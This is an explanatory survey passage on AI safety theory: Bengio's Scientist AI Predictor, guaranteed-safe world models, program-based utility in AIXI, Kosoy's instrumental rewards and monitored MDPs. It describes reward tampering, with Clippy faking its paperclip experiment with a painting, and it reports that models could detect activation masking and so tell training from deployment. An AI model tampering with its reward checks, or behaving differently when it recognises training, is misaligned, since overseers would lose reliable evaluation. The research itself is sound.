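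*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the central component, the Predictor. The Predictor takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$, and estimates the probability that $y$ is true given a fixed dataset. The main requirement is that no part of training may depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, illustrates the danger of such dependence with a footballer who forecasts that his own team will lose and then throws the match.

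The requirement resembles the step in Hibbard's proof where the history is complete before the agent reports. It also applies to repeated training. Developers must not choose between versions of the Predictor based on how each version's forecasts turned out after release, though they may add the outcomes to the dataset for a later training run.

The 2026 design also addresses Demski's objection. Before training, a process called contextualization rewrites ordinary text as a record of who claimed what, and reserves plain factual statements for measurements, proofs and similar data. "Alice labelled this scene a bridge" and "this scene contains a bridge" become separate variables, and one possible explanation of the first is that the second is true. The Predictor then learns something about Alice from a mislabelled scene, and its concept of a bridge does not change.

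The meaning of the factual variable still depends on the learned model, because for most claims the data contain only records of what people said. Bengio and colleagues assume that learning will tend to favor facts as explanations, because one fact can account for many people's claims. They also assume that the distinction between facts and claims will carry over to subjects with few direct measurements. They describe both assumptions as premises to test.

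Their theorem addresses a weakness that Hibbard's proposition leaves open, which is that a real learner only approximates the ideal. They group all possible Predictors into bands with similar training error. Let $R_{shell}$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and $C_{bad}$ the most that training can multiply that share. At every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{bad}\, R_{shell}$$

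If at most one in a billion Predictors in each band were dangerous, and training multiplied that share by no more than 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. The proof is a short calculation, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice. Searching a band could refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by finding many of them, but finding none would not confirm it.

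Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous Predictors are rare because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For example, if the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, harming 100 users might require it to wrongly approve 100 replies for each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small because the errors are treated as independent. A single false belief, such as that one manipulative style of reply is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors at once, and the share might then be closer to 1%.

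The Predictor supplies no values. A surrounding program, the scaffold, decides whether to release an answer based on the Predictor's estimate of how much the release would raise the probability of a harm that the designers have specified. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause a harm on the designers' list, so the scaffold withholds it. LawZero says that the Predictor can estimate whether an action violates a moral principle but does not care about the principle.

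Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm robust enough to withstand an optimising agent would arguably solve the alignment problem. Their proposal can use a less robust definition, because the definition affects only which answers the scaffold releases. It still assumes that the combined risk of many individually acceptable answers is acceptable.

*AI Safety* (2026) describes a larger system in which the scaffold would also receive a goal, make plans and propose actions such as installing a software patch. The 2026 theorem does not cover such agents. Neither does Hibbard's proposition, which covers only the agent that reports a model.

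Nobody had demonstrated a complete Scientist AI by late 2026. The July 2026 paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves empirical tests to future work. LawZero (2026) announced the same month that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. In November, the Canadian site Be Giant reported in *How to keep AI in check?* that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

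In an experiment, LawZero researchers found that existing language models could detect when someone had masked or added noise to their internal activations, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used this kind of masking in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could recognise that it is in training by detecting the masking. That would matter for any design that relies on a system behaving the same way in training and in use.

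### Safety specifications over explicit models

A related line of work has people and AI systems write the world model in a formal language. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its environment, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. The model should include every future effect relevant to the specification, but it can leave out other details. Where it simplifies, it should overestimate the possible effects.

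Writing the model by hand avoids the problem of finding a person or a bridge in a learned program, because the designers give the model's variables their meaning. This extends Hibbard's case of a known environment to larger systems. However, somebody has to produce an accurate model, and a guarantee does not cover effects the model omits. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that such models "remain challenging to construct".

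The British research agency ARIA funds Safeguarded AI, the largest programme of this kind covered here. According to ARIA, the programme's theory teams are to define languages for world models, probabilistic specifications and proof certificates, which are arguments that a computer can check efficiently. A specification might limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Bengio's scaffold makes a similar comparison before it releases an answer.

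The programme changed direction in November 2025. It had planned to spend £18 million on specialised machine learning, but general AI systems were improving so fast that ARIA judged it better to broaden the tools those systems could use (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). In May 2026 the programme director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards had also become less likely. By then the programme had allocated all the money for its tools and chosen cybersecurity as their first application, though it was still developing them. It ends in late 2027.

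Ammann's programme handles human values separately from modelling, but it does not infer them from behaviour. It includes plans to study how people affected by a system can deliberate about acceptable risks and combine their preferences, including when they only partly know those preferences. Their conclusions would then become part of the specification. People can inspect and dispute a written specification more easily than the ratings of modelled people, but they first have to write down their values, which Hibbard thought they could not do accurately.

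## Why can two programs with the same predictions receive different utilities?

People who write a world model by hand decide what its variables mean, but no one does this for AIXI's environment programs. Many of these programs work differently inside but return the same percepts, and a utility function that depends on their internal workings can score them differently. The agent's choice then depends on the programs' prior weights, which no experience can correct.

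### Evidence cannot separate equivalent programs

Write $q(a_1..a_m)$ for the percepts that program $q$ returns when it receives the actions $a_1..a_m$. Two programs $q$ and $q'$ are observationally equivalent if

$$q(a_1..a_m) = q'(a_1..a_m)$$

for every number of cycles $m$ and every sequence of actions. This includes sequences the agent never tries. Programs that have agreed so far are not equivalent if they disagree about some experiment the agent could still run.

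A dispute about quantum mechanics shows how strict the condition of making the same predictions is. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe, while in the Copenhagen interpretation only one does. *A note on the description complexity of physical theories*, a 2010 post on LessWrong, argues that the two make the same testable predictions and are therefore one hypothesis. A commenter replied that the interpretations disagree about whether branches containing whole populations of observers could interfere with each other. Nobody can test this today, but if a test is possible in principle, the two interpretations aren't equivalent.

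AIXI removes a program when the history contradicts it. Equivalent programs are contradicted at the same moment or never, and as long as they remain, their odds are

$$\frac{2^{-\ell(q)}}{2^{-\ell(q')}} = 2^{\ell(q') - \ell(q)}$$

If two programs give every history the same probability, Bayes' rule always multiplies their weights by the same number. A program that is three bits shorter than its equivalent therefore stays eight times as likely for the agent's whole life. This is also true of programs that make random choices.

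We can group programs that make the same predictions into classes. Percepts can change a class's total weight, but not how that weight is divided among its programs. For a given sequence of actions, the agent's expected utility within a class is a weighted average like the one in Heinisch's lemma, except that its weights never change. An agent with enough computing power could calculate this average before its first action and never have reason to revise it. The utility functions that Wyeth and Hutter study score only histories. All the programs in a class return the same history for those actions, so they get the same score, and the average doesn't depend on the weights.

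### Two islands

Suppose an agent can ship medicine to a northern island (action A) or a southern island (action B), and people live on only one of them. In program N the people live in the north, and in program S they live in the south. The agent never receives news from either island, so the two programs return the same percepts whatever it does. No other program fits the history. $U$ is 1 if the medicine reaches people and 0 otherwise.

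| | Length of N | Length of S | Probability of N | Probability of S | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First universal machine | 10 bits | 11 bits | 2/3 | 1/3 | A, worth 2/3 |
| Second universal machine | 12 bits | 10 bits | 1/5 | 4/5 | B, worth 4/5 |

On the first machine, N has weight 1/1,024 and S has weight 1/2,048, so N is twice as likely as S. On the second, N has weight 1/4,096 and S has weight 1/1,024, so S is four times as likely as N. Two agents with the same utility function and history but different machines would disagree forever.

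A traveller could settle the question by visiting the islands. But if the traveller's report could ever reach the agent, N and S would predict different reports, so they would not be equivalent. Most things people care about, such as patients and bridges, leave traces that could reach the agent. Strict equivalence matters mainly for things that the agent can affect but can never get evidence about.

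### Why the choice of machine matters more for utilities

Sterkenburg reports that many people see the choice of universal machine as a main challenge for Solomonoff's theory. The usual answer is that the choice matters less as evidence accumulates. If two machines can each imitate the other with $c$ extra bits, switching between them changes no program's length by more than $c$ bits. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a hypothesis's weight in the normalised prior then changes by a factor of at most $4^c$, with up to $2^c$ from the change in length and up to $2^c$ from rescaling the weights. The paper's guarantee for trained predictors keeps its form when the machine changes, but its constants may be large.

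The odds between two programs also change by at most a factor of $4^c$, since both lengths can shift. On the islands, the lengths changed by at most 2 bits, so the odds could have changed by up to a factor of 16. They changed by a factor of 8, from 2:1 to 1:4, which was enough to reverse the decision.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that the priors of different machines converge with more data, so the choice of machine matters less and less for predictions. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, objects that nobody has unlimited data. On some contrived machine, "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door" is a very short program, and a person deciding whether to go next door has only finite evidence against it. Still, that person could look through a window, and a clear view of an empty room would count against Bigfoot on any machine.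 The agent with the medicine can't make any observation that would favor one program over the other, because both make the same predictions.

Vanessa Kosoy and a commenter argued about this difference in 2015, under her post *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*. She considered an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. To let the agent care about gliders in any universe, she represented each universe as an infinite sequence of bits and chose a code that translates bits into cells. Switching codes has the same effect as changing the prior probabilities by a factor of up to about $2^K$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that converts between the codes.

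The commenter replied that $2^K$ is a large factor. It does little harm in prediction, where it can cause at most $K$ errors, but here it applies to utilities, and an agent can't get evidence about those in the same way. Kosoy answered that the effect is about as large as that of switching universal machines, and becomes negligible for agents with a lot of evidence. The commenter also objected that a strange enough code could make the agent take almost any silly action, and Kosoy replied that a strange enough universal machine could do the same.

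The commenter's objection holds for equivalent programs, because more evidence can't distinguish them. Suppose one machine can imitate the other using a 20-bit program. The total extra penalty for a predictor on the worse machine is then at most 20 bits, however long the sequence. But an agent that ships medicine to the wrong island loses a shipment every cycle, so its total loss keeps growing.

An ordinary reward-maximising AIXI can also be stuck with its prior. Hutter described AIXI in 2012 as essentially uniquely defined, but in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) he and Jan Leike showed how much its behaviour can depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. For a finite lifetime, there is a universal prior under which AIXI values every action equally. A more curious agent could find the evidence that AIXI misses when it keeps a bad prior because it explores too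 little, but curiosity would not help on the islands.

One response is to accept only conclusions that hold on every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a theory that makes only the predictions that do not depend on the machine. An agent that applied this standard to its decisions could not rank the islands, since A is better on one machine and B on the other, so it would need another rule to choose between them.

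### How equivalent programs differ inside

Equivalent programs may store the same world in different codes. Kosoy gives three codes for the Game of Life. The bits 1, 0, 1, 1 mean full, empty, full, full if 1 stands for a full cell, and empty, full, empty, empty if 0 does. In the third code, a cell is full when the number of 1s up to and including its bit is odd, so the same bits mean full, full, empty, full. A utility function written for one code would detect gliders in the wrong places, or none at all, in a program that used another. It could therefore assign different utilities to programs that describe the same cells, a preference that would be hard to defend.

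A program can also write marks on its tape and never read them again. The instructions for writing them add a few bits to the program and don't affect the percepts. But a utility function that searches the tape for patients might find something that resembles one in those marks.

The programs' variables can differ too. Physicists can describe a moving body by its position and velocity, as in Lagrangian mechanics, or by its position and momentum, as in Hamiltonian mechanics. *A note on the description complexity of physical theories* observes that a programmer could turn a Lagrangian program into one with a Hamiltonian structure through a series of edits that each leave its output unchanged. A utility function that referred to momentum could use a variable in the final program, but would have to calculate momentum in the original.

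Finally, a program may compute things that never reach its output. Another commenter on Kosoy's post gave the example of a program whose output starts very late in a universe's history, so the machine may first have to compute everything that happened before. The commenter asked why an agent should care only about the output bits and not about these hidden computations, which would make the output much less important if they counted. The utility function in Kosoy's post depends only on the output, so it gives the same score to every program that produces the same sequence. Mennen's $U$ can count the hidden events because it depends on the whole computation.

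### A hidden region that outweighs everything else

Hidden computation affects utility most when the utility function counts things. Suppose program V is 1,000 bits long and contains 8 billion people. Program H is 100 bits longer and contains the same people plus $10^{50}$ more in a sealed region, which receives the agent's actions as input but never affects a percept. Action A saves a million of the visible people in both programs. Action B does nothing in V, but in H it saves everyone in the sealed region.

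H has odds of $2^{-100}$ relative to V, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. An agent that counts lives saved expects to save a million with action A and about $8 \times 10^{19}$ with action B, so it chooses B and lets a million people die to benefit a region it will never have any evidence for.

A mirror image of H, a program in which action B kills the people in the sealed region, cancels H exactly only if the two programs have the same length. If the mirror image is one bit longer, it has half the weight of H, and B still has an expected advantage of about $4 \times 10^{19}$ lives. If it is one bit shorter, B does enormous expected harm. The agent's decision about a million visible people would therefore depend on a one-bit difference in program length.

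The prior limits the total weight of long programs. For programs that output a given string, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states that those at least $k$ bits longer than the shortest one share a posterior probability of at most $C\,2^{-k}$, where $C$ is a constant. If utility stays between 0 and 1, programs with at least 100 extra bits can shift the expected value by at most $C\,2^{-100}$. A bounded utility function, which de Blanc's result already favours for other reasons, keeps such programs from dominating. But it has much less effect on a hidden region that adds only three bits, which would have a probability of 1/9 if V were the only alternative. It doesn't help with the islands, where every utility was already 0 or 1.

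### When no program matches the world

So far we have assumed that some program in the mixture matches the world exactly. A commenter on one of Heinisch's posts granted that program-based utility works in that case, which requires a computable environment and an agent that runs on a more powerful kind of computer outside it. The commenter thought it more reasonable to assume that the environment is at least as complex as the agent. Then $U$ scores only approximations of the environment, and the evidence selects these for predicting percepts, not for getting utilities right.

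Suppose two programs predict the readings of a hospital's sensors. One tracks the patients correctly but models the sensors' noise crudely. The other models the noise very well but treats every patient as healthy. The patients' condition seldom affects the readings, so the second program predicts better by an average of 0.01 bits per reading. If the first program is 50 bits shorter, the two are equally likely after 5,000 readings. After 10,000 readings, the second is about $10^{15}$ times as likely, and the agent acts almost entirely on a model in which nobody is ill. If the programs made identical predictions, the readings would not change their relative odds.

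This doesn't always happen. If doctors, relatives and records all respond to a patient's condition, a model that is wrong about the condition will make many bad predictions. The objection is that the construction doesn't guarantee such a connection between predictions and what an arbitrary utility function values. Guarantees like the one in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* bound prediction errors, so they can't supply this connection.

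A designer could require utility to be smooth, so that programs with nearly the same predictions get nearly the same utility. The commenter said that relying on such a condition skips exactly the part that needs an argument. Also, if the difference in utility between two programs is at most some constant times the difference in their predictions, then programs with the same predictions must get the same utility, and the agent could no longer care which island has people on it.

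### Caring about the unseen, or preferring one label to another

Mennen designed the construction so that an agent could care about things that never reach its inputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gives a reason to want this in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*. Suppose someone sends a photon towards an empty part of space. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon will eventually be so far away that nobody on Earth could ever detect it again. Yudkowsky rejects the rule that anything we can't see doesn't exist, and the same reasoning applies to a ship full of colonists that travels too far away to detect. We wouldn't bother to send the ship if we thought it would stop existing on the way.

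One reader restated this as a choice between two simulations, one that keeps everything beyond the boundary and one that deletes it. The deletion rule takes extra code, and if that code is 5 bits long, the ship's survival is 32 times as likely as its deletion, so the agent has a good reason to launch. A utility function that scored the two simulations alike could still reward the launch, but it could not make the reward depend on whether the passengers go on living. Matolcsi also treats unseen things as worth caring about. He defines everyday probabilities with imagined bets whose prize is a happy planet that appears far away and has no contact with Earth.

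In her 2019 essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy argues against rewarding differences that no experiment could detect. In her example, Alice donates to fight malaria and usually doesn't see the people she helps, but they exist and somebody can measure how they are doing. Kosoy contrasts this with an Alice who values a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to how the world behaves. She regards this as a defect in the reward function, because it attaches value to "just abstract labels in a model". She fixes it by defining rewards over states that an experiment could tell apart.

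The 2010 post on physical theories treats the prior similarly. It proposes measuring a theory's complexity by the shortest program that makes the same predictions, so that equivalent theories count as one hypothesis. Its author later added that the post was technically correct but "horribly confused on some levels". The proposal may suit prediction, but it does not help an agent that scores hidden events. An agent that kept only the shortest program in each class would be certain of N on the first machine and certain of S on the second, so the disagreement about the islands would be total.

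Neither the colonists nor the monster ever affects a percept, so observational equivalence does not distinguish them. Someone who wants an agent to value the colonists and ignore the monster needs a further criterion. Program length is one candidate, since a universe that keeps the colonists follows the same laws everywhere, while the monster is an addition. But the islands example shows that which program is shorter can depend on the machine.

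The prior over equivalent programs can also represent how much an agent cares about each program, rather than a belief. The computer engineer Wei Dai sets out this option in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, where all possible worlds are real and probabilities represent how much a person cares about each one. Kosoy made a related suggestion in 2015. If only the product of utility and prior has meaning, changing the universal machine amounts to changing the utility function.

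The islands are an example. Suppose the agent on the second machine still valued a successful delivery in N at 1 but valued one in S at only 1/8. The products would be $2^{-12}$ for N and $2^{-10}/8 = 2^{-13}$ for S, so the agent would favour A by 2 to 1, just as the agent on the first machine does. Nobody could tell the two agents apart by which island they supply. On this view, neither agent has a false belief about the islands. A designer who accepts this view has to choose the machine as carefully as the utility function. The designer also can no longer separate values from beliefs when comparing equivalent programs, and that separation was the main practical advantage of program-based utility.

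## Can utility be limited to differences that an experiment could detect?

Equivalent programs cause trouble only if the utility function scores them differently, so a designer could require equal scores for all programs that make the same predictions. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* develops this idea for agents that learn by trial and error. The agent's goal may depend on things it rarely perceives, provided that some experiment could give it information about them. This restriction lets her prove that, under certain conditions, the agent learns to pursue a hidden goal.

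### A goal that no agent could learn

Her Example 1 is a world with three states. The agent starts in a state worth 1/2 and is then always in either a good state worth 1 or a bad state worth 0. It has two actions, $a_-$ and $a_+$, and it receives the same observation whatever happens. Under one hypothesis, $a_+$ always leads to the good state and $a_-$ to the bad one. Under the other, the actions have the opposite effects.

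The agent knows what each state is worth. It could reach the good state in one step from anywhere, so no mistake is permanent. But it never receives any evidence about which action to take. If it considers both hypotheses equally likely, it can expect only about half of the available reward, like the agent with the two levers.

Averaging the hidden reward would only disguise the problem. Kosoy traces it to a reward function that gives different rewards to two states that no experiment could tell apart.

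### States defined by what the agent would observe

Kosoy addresses this by attaching rewards to instrumental states. An instrumental state is a complete table of the probabilities of the agent's future observations under each way it could act from now on. She builds the table one step at a time. With no steps left, there is nothing to observe, so there is only one state. A state with one step left gives the probability of each observation after each action. A state with two steps left also gives, for each action and each observation that might follow it, a state with one step left. Repeating this without limit produces the full table.

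Two tables that give the same probabilities under every policy are the same table. In Example 1, every state under either hypothesis has a table that gives the same observation forever, so a reward function must assign all the states the same value. The agent that ships medicine to one of two islands gets the same reward wherever it sends the shipment, because no news ever comes back. The choice of universal machine can no longer affect which island it prefers.

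Heinisch's environment-specific utility functions also depend on the probabilities of percepts, not on how a program computes them. Kosoy adds two conditions that Heinisch's functions need not meet.

Her reward function must be affine, which means that a mixture of two states earns the average of their rewards. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ are instrumental states and $p$ is a probability, then

$$R(p\mu + (1-p)\nu) = p\,R(\mu) + (1-p)\,R(\nu)$$

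The affine condition looks like the usual rule for valuing a gamble, but it also requires different mixtures that produce the same table to have the same value. For example, an agent might be able to test a battery for resistance to heat or to cold, with either test destroying the battery. In one shipment, half the batteries would pass both tests and the other half would fail both. In another, half would pass only the heat test and half only the cold test. In both shipments, a battery has a 1/2 chance of passing whichever test the agent runs, so the shipments have the same table. A designer who valued batteries that would get the same result on both tests would give the first shipment a value of 1 and the second a value of 0. The affine condition excludes this reward function, since it again depends on something no experiment could reveal.

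The reward function must also be continuous, like the utility functions of Wyeth and Hutter, so that the distant future has little effect on it. For example, a designer could not give 1 to every world in which a lamp eventually lights up and 0 to a world in which it never does. A lamp that first lights up in step 1,000,000 looks the same as a dead one for the first 999,999 steps, and no experiment of fixed length could detect every lamp that eventually lights up.

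### Every such reward is the result of an experiment

Kosoy's Theorem 1 connects these conditions to actual tests. She defines an experiment as a policy that can choose to stop and that, in every possible environment, eventually does so with probability 1. A scoring rule $r$ then assigns a number to the history $h$ that the experiment produced. For an experiment $\pi$ and a bounded scoring rule, the reward of an instrumental state is the average score the agent would get by starting the experiment there:

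$$R(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu\pi}\,[r(h)]$$

By the theorem, every reward function of this form is continuous and affine. Conversely, every continuous affine reward function with values between 0 and 1 can be produced by an experiment with scores between −2 and 2.

One run of the experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward, but the estimate may differ from the reward. Suppose the reward for a battery is the average of its chances of passing a heat test and a cold test. The agent can toss a coin to choose a test, then score 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the battery has a 0.9 chance of surviving heat and a 0.5 chance of surviving cold, the reward is 0.7, although the score of any single test is 0 or 1. The test destroys the battery, but this doesn't affect the reward, because the reward belongs to the state in which the experiment began.

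In the first direction of the proof, the reward is affine because a mixture of states produces a matching mixture of histories. Since the experiment must stop in every environment, very long runs are improbable in all of them, so the distant future hardly affects the average score. For the other direction, Kosoy approximates the reward by functions of the first few steps and writes it as a rough approximation plus a series of ever finer corrections. The experiment picks one of these terms at random, with a higher chance for larger terms, measures it and scales up the result. She chooses the approximations so that the sizes of the corrections add up to less than 1, which keeps the scores within 2.

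The theorem proves that an experiment exists, but it doesn't guarantee that the experiment is short or easy to run. Kosoy shows that the experiment's average length stays below some limit in all environments if the effect of later steps on the reward shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

### Paperclips behind a shutter

An agent with such a reward function can spend most of its time without seeing what it values. Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy, an imaginary agent that wants paperclips. Clippy stands outside a closed box that holds scrap metal, mechanical arms and a few mice that cause damage. Levers on the outside control the arms, which can bend the metal into paperclips. Sounds from the box hint at what is happening inside.

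The box has a window with a shutter. Opening the shutter shows Clippy the metal's current state, but it also makes the arms move chaotically and ruin whatever they have made. Clippy can't control the arms until the shutter closes again.

Clippy's reward could be the number of paperclips it would see if it opened the shutter now. Clippy should then open the shutter occasionally to learn what the levers do, and otherwise keep it closed so the paperclips survive. If Clippy's reward were the number of paperclips it actually sees, it would have to destroy them to get any reward.

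Because this reward depends on what an experiment would show, Clippy could raise it by tampering permanently with the experiment. Suppose Clippy permanently replaced the window with a painting of paperclips. Every later look would show paperclips, so the reward would be as high as if the box were full of real ones. A removable painting wouldn't cause this problem, since the experiment can begin by taking it down. To guard against a permanent one, the designer needs an experiment that Clippy can't fake, perhaps one that also weighs the box.

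Kosoy considers a wider class of reward functions that depend on the history as well as the instrumental state. Such a function could give no reward after the history shows Clippy installing the painting. However, the designer would have to foresee the trick, as with Mennen's penalties for tampering.

### What the regret bound guarantees

Kosoy's Theorem 2 shows that an agent can learn to maximise rewards of this kind when it sees the state of the world but doesn't know what the state is worth. Her example is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. The robot can see which balls are gold, but it doesn't know whether gold is heavier than silver until it weighs some.

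The agent in the proof picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for an episode of random length. It then runs the experiment that estimates the reward of its present state, updates its beliefs and starts again. By the theorem, the agent's average regret per step falls to zero as its horizon grows, roughly in proportion to 1 over the cube root of the horizon. The bound is larger when experiments take longer, when the possible reward functions vary in more ways, and when the agent loses more reward from being in a bad position.

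Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on average regret is about 0.01 per step for an agent with a horizon of a million steps. When the agent can perceive its reward, the bound falls with the square root of the horizon, which would give 0.001. The difference comes from testing, which takes time but speeds up learning. In Kosoy's proof, the best compromise for a million steps is an episode of roughly 100 steps between experiments, so that testing and ignorance each cause a loss of about 1%.

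The bound assumes that there are no traps. However long the horizon, the total reward available from the best starting state exceeds that from the worst by only a limited amount, so the agent can recover from any mistake after losing only a limited amount of reward. A robot that could break its only arm would violate this assumption. Kosoy's proof also assumes that there are finitely many states and that the agent can see them, so it doesn't cover Clippy, who can't see inside the box. She left the case of hidden states for a later essay.

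### The robot that should sacrifice itself

The agent's death is also a trap, and it causes a deeper problem for instrumental states. Kosoy gives the example of a bodyguard robot that may be able to stop assassins' bullets only with its own body. The sacrifice makes sense if it gives the person it protects time to escape.

Kosoy's framework assumes that actions and observations go on forever. The simplest way to include death is to add a special observation that the agent receives at every step after it is destroyed and never before. But then every world in which the robot is destroyed has the same table, so they must all have the same reward, whether or not the person escaped.

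Suppose a living person is worth 1 in each step, a dead one is worth 0, and the robot's destruction is worth 0.5. The robot blocks the bullets if the person would otherwise die, because 0.5 is more than 0. But it also blocks them when a second assassin is certain to kill the person a moment later, and it would even destroy itself after the person had died. Changing the 0.5 doesn't solve this, since the robot's reward after its destruction can't depend on whether it saved anyone.

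Kosoy suggests three solutions. In the first, the agent continues as a "ghost" that still receives observations of the physical world but can no longer affect it. A preference for simple programs might produce such hypotheses. If the robot has a camera in a room, the simplest program that predicts its images may keep showing the room after the robot's shutdown. Worlds with different outcomes would then have different tables. Kosoy calls this construct very fragile and doubts that it would guarantee reasonable behaviour.

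A designer could instead give up the guarantee of learning and require only that the agent act as well as its beliefs allow. The designer could then assign different rewards to states that all produce the observation of death. Kosoy thinks this requirement is too weak, because it guarantees nothing about any particular environment, and too strong, because finding the best action takes an infeasible amount of computation.

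Her third suggestion uses Delegative Reinforcement Learning, in which the agent can let an external advisor act for it and so avoid every trap the advisor knows about. Rewards for states after death could then be arbitrary. Rewards for states in which the agent is alive would still have to depend on experiments, which the agent would need a safe way to carry out. She thinks it plausible that one could prove that the agent learns under these conditions, but leaves the proof to future work. Such an agent would also help shut itself down if its advisor recommended it. However, a designer would have to trust the advisor, since the advisor's knowledge replaces the experiments.

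### Values that no test could inform

The restriction also excludes some values that many people hold. Once Yudkowsky's colonists are out of reach, a world where they live has the same table as a world where they die, so an instrumental reward function can't favour their survival. A designer could reward the agent for the food and spare parts on the ship while someone can still inspect them. But the agent would then value these stand-ins and not the colonists' survival.

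The test also depends on the agent's abilities, because the table contains only its actions and observations. A doctor can measure a patient's pain, but if neither the doctor's report nor anything else about the patient could ever reach the agent, its reward can't depend on that pain. Connecting the agent to the hospital's records would let its reward depend on more things. So a designer has to give the agent a way to check every value they specify.

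### Agents that sometimes cannot see their reward

Researchers have built agents for a simpler version of this problem, the monitored Markov decision process, in which a monitor may hide the reward. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the framework. The agent still has to find out how to observe rewards, and it may have to give up some reward to do so.

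Many learning algorithms explore through optimism. They assign a high value to everything the agent hasn't tried and lower the value if the reward is disappointing. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, describe a case where this fails. Their agent starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at that end and a large coin at the other. It sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, and pressing the button carries a small penalty. The optimistic agent avoids the penalty and walks to the nearer coin. It sees no reward, so it has no reason to lower its estimate, and it goes back to the same coin every time.

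The solution separates exploration from reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. When the logarithm of the elapsed time is large compared with the lowest count, the agent heads for the state and action it has tried least. Otherwise it takes the action that currently looks best. The agent can always see its own counts, so a hidden reward can't mislead its exploration.

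They tested the method on small grid tasks with five kinds of monitor. One hid nonzero rewards half the time. The other four required a request, a button, an available expert or a correct sequence of penalized actions. Over 100 runs of each task, the method nearly always found the best policy, while four standard exploration methods did much worse once rewards were hidden. In all the tasks with a monitor, the best policy is to collect the large coin without accepting a penalty to see its value, just as Clippy should usually keep the shutter closed.

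This method assumes that the agent has some way to observe every reward. Kazemipour and colleagues dropped that assumption with their pessimistic agent, which treats a reward it can never observe as the worst possible one. In one of their tasks, the agent has to reach a treasure worth 1 while avoiding a snake worth −10 and some squares that are also worth −10 but whose reward it can never observe. Even when the monitor was switched on, it revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time. The agent learned to avoid the hidden squares and collect the treasure, while the 2024 method kept returning to those squares. When the researchers told the agent how the monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps on average.

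The pessimistic agent beat the 2024 method on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other five. Kazemipour and colleagues' bound on learning time is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero chance of observing a reward. Learning with a monitor that works 5% of the time can thus take 20 times as long as with one that always works, and they show that no algorithm can essentially improve on this dependence. Kosoy's restriction would exclude the hidden squares' costs from the reward function, whereas the pessimistic agent includes them and so avoids some squares that might be harmless.

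An agent can act well without testing everything. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, study an agent that learns from a fixed record of past behaviour without rewards and can request the true reward for only a few recorded states. It trains a reward model on the answers to predict the rest. They prove a bound on the agent's shortfall that depends on the recorded behaviour, which the agent can't change, and on the uncertainty about rewards in the states that the best policy would visit. Uncertainty about rewards in other states doesn't affect the bound.

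Since the agent doesn't know the best policy, the method requests rewards that are uncertain and lie on the way to states with high value under its current model. The table shows the share of states that needed a reward label before the agent reached 95% of the return it would get with all rewards.

| Task | Both criteria | On the way to valued states only | Uncertainty only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
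| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.46% | 1.96% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.51% | 2.79% | 2.88% |
| Simulated running robot | 0.71% | 4.10% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

In a simple navigation task with two rooms, the method needed labels for 3.17% of the states. The best competing method in each of the four tasks needed 1.6 to 4.3 times as many labels. In the large maze, 0.15% of the states is still about 6,000 labels, and someone has to supply each one correctly. These labels are easier to get than the results of Kosoy's experiments, which may take many steps and destroy what they measure.

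A reward model's success at filling in rewards that nobody can check depends on whether the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* tests this with a simulated robot that waters plants in a room. Watering a dry plant gives a reward of 1, and watering a wet one gives −1. In one version, the robot sees its rewards only in the left half of the room. Without further assumptions the task is unsolvable, because watering could be bad in the right half. The robot's neural network generalized from the left half to the right, where its errors were only 1.004 times as large. The robot watered the plants in both halves.

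The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where watering a cactus carries a penalty of 1 that the robot never sees. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants. Its reward errors were now more than two billion times as large on the unmonitored side as on the monitored side, partly because the errors there were almost zero.

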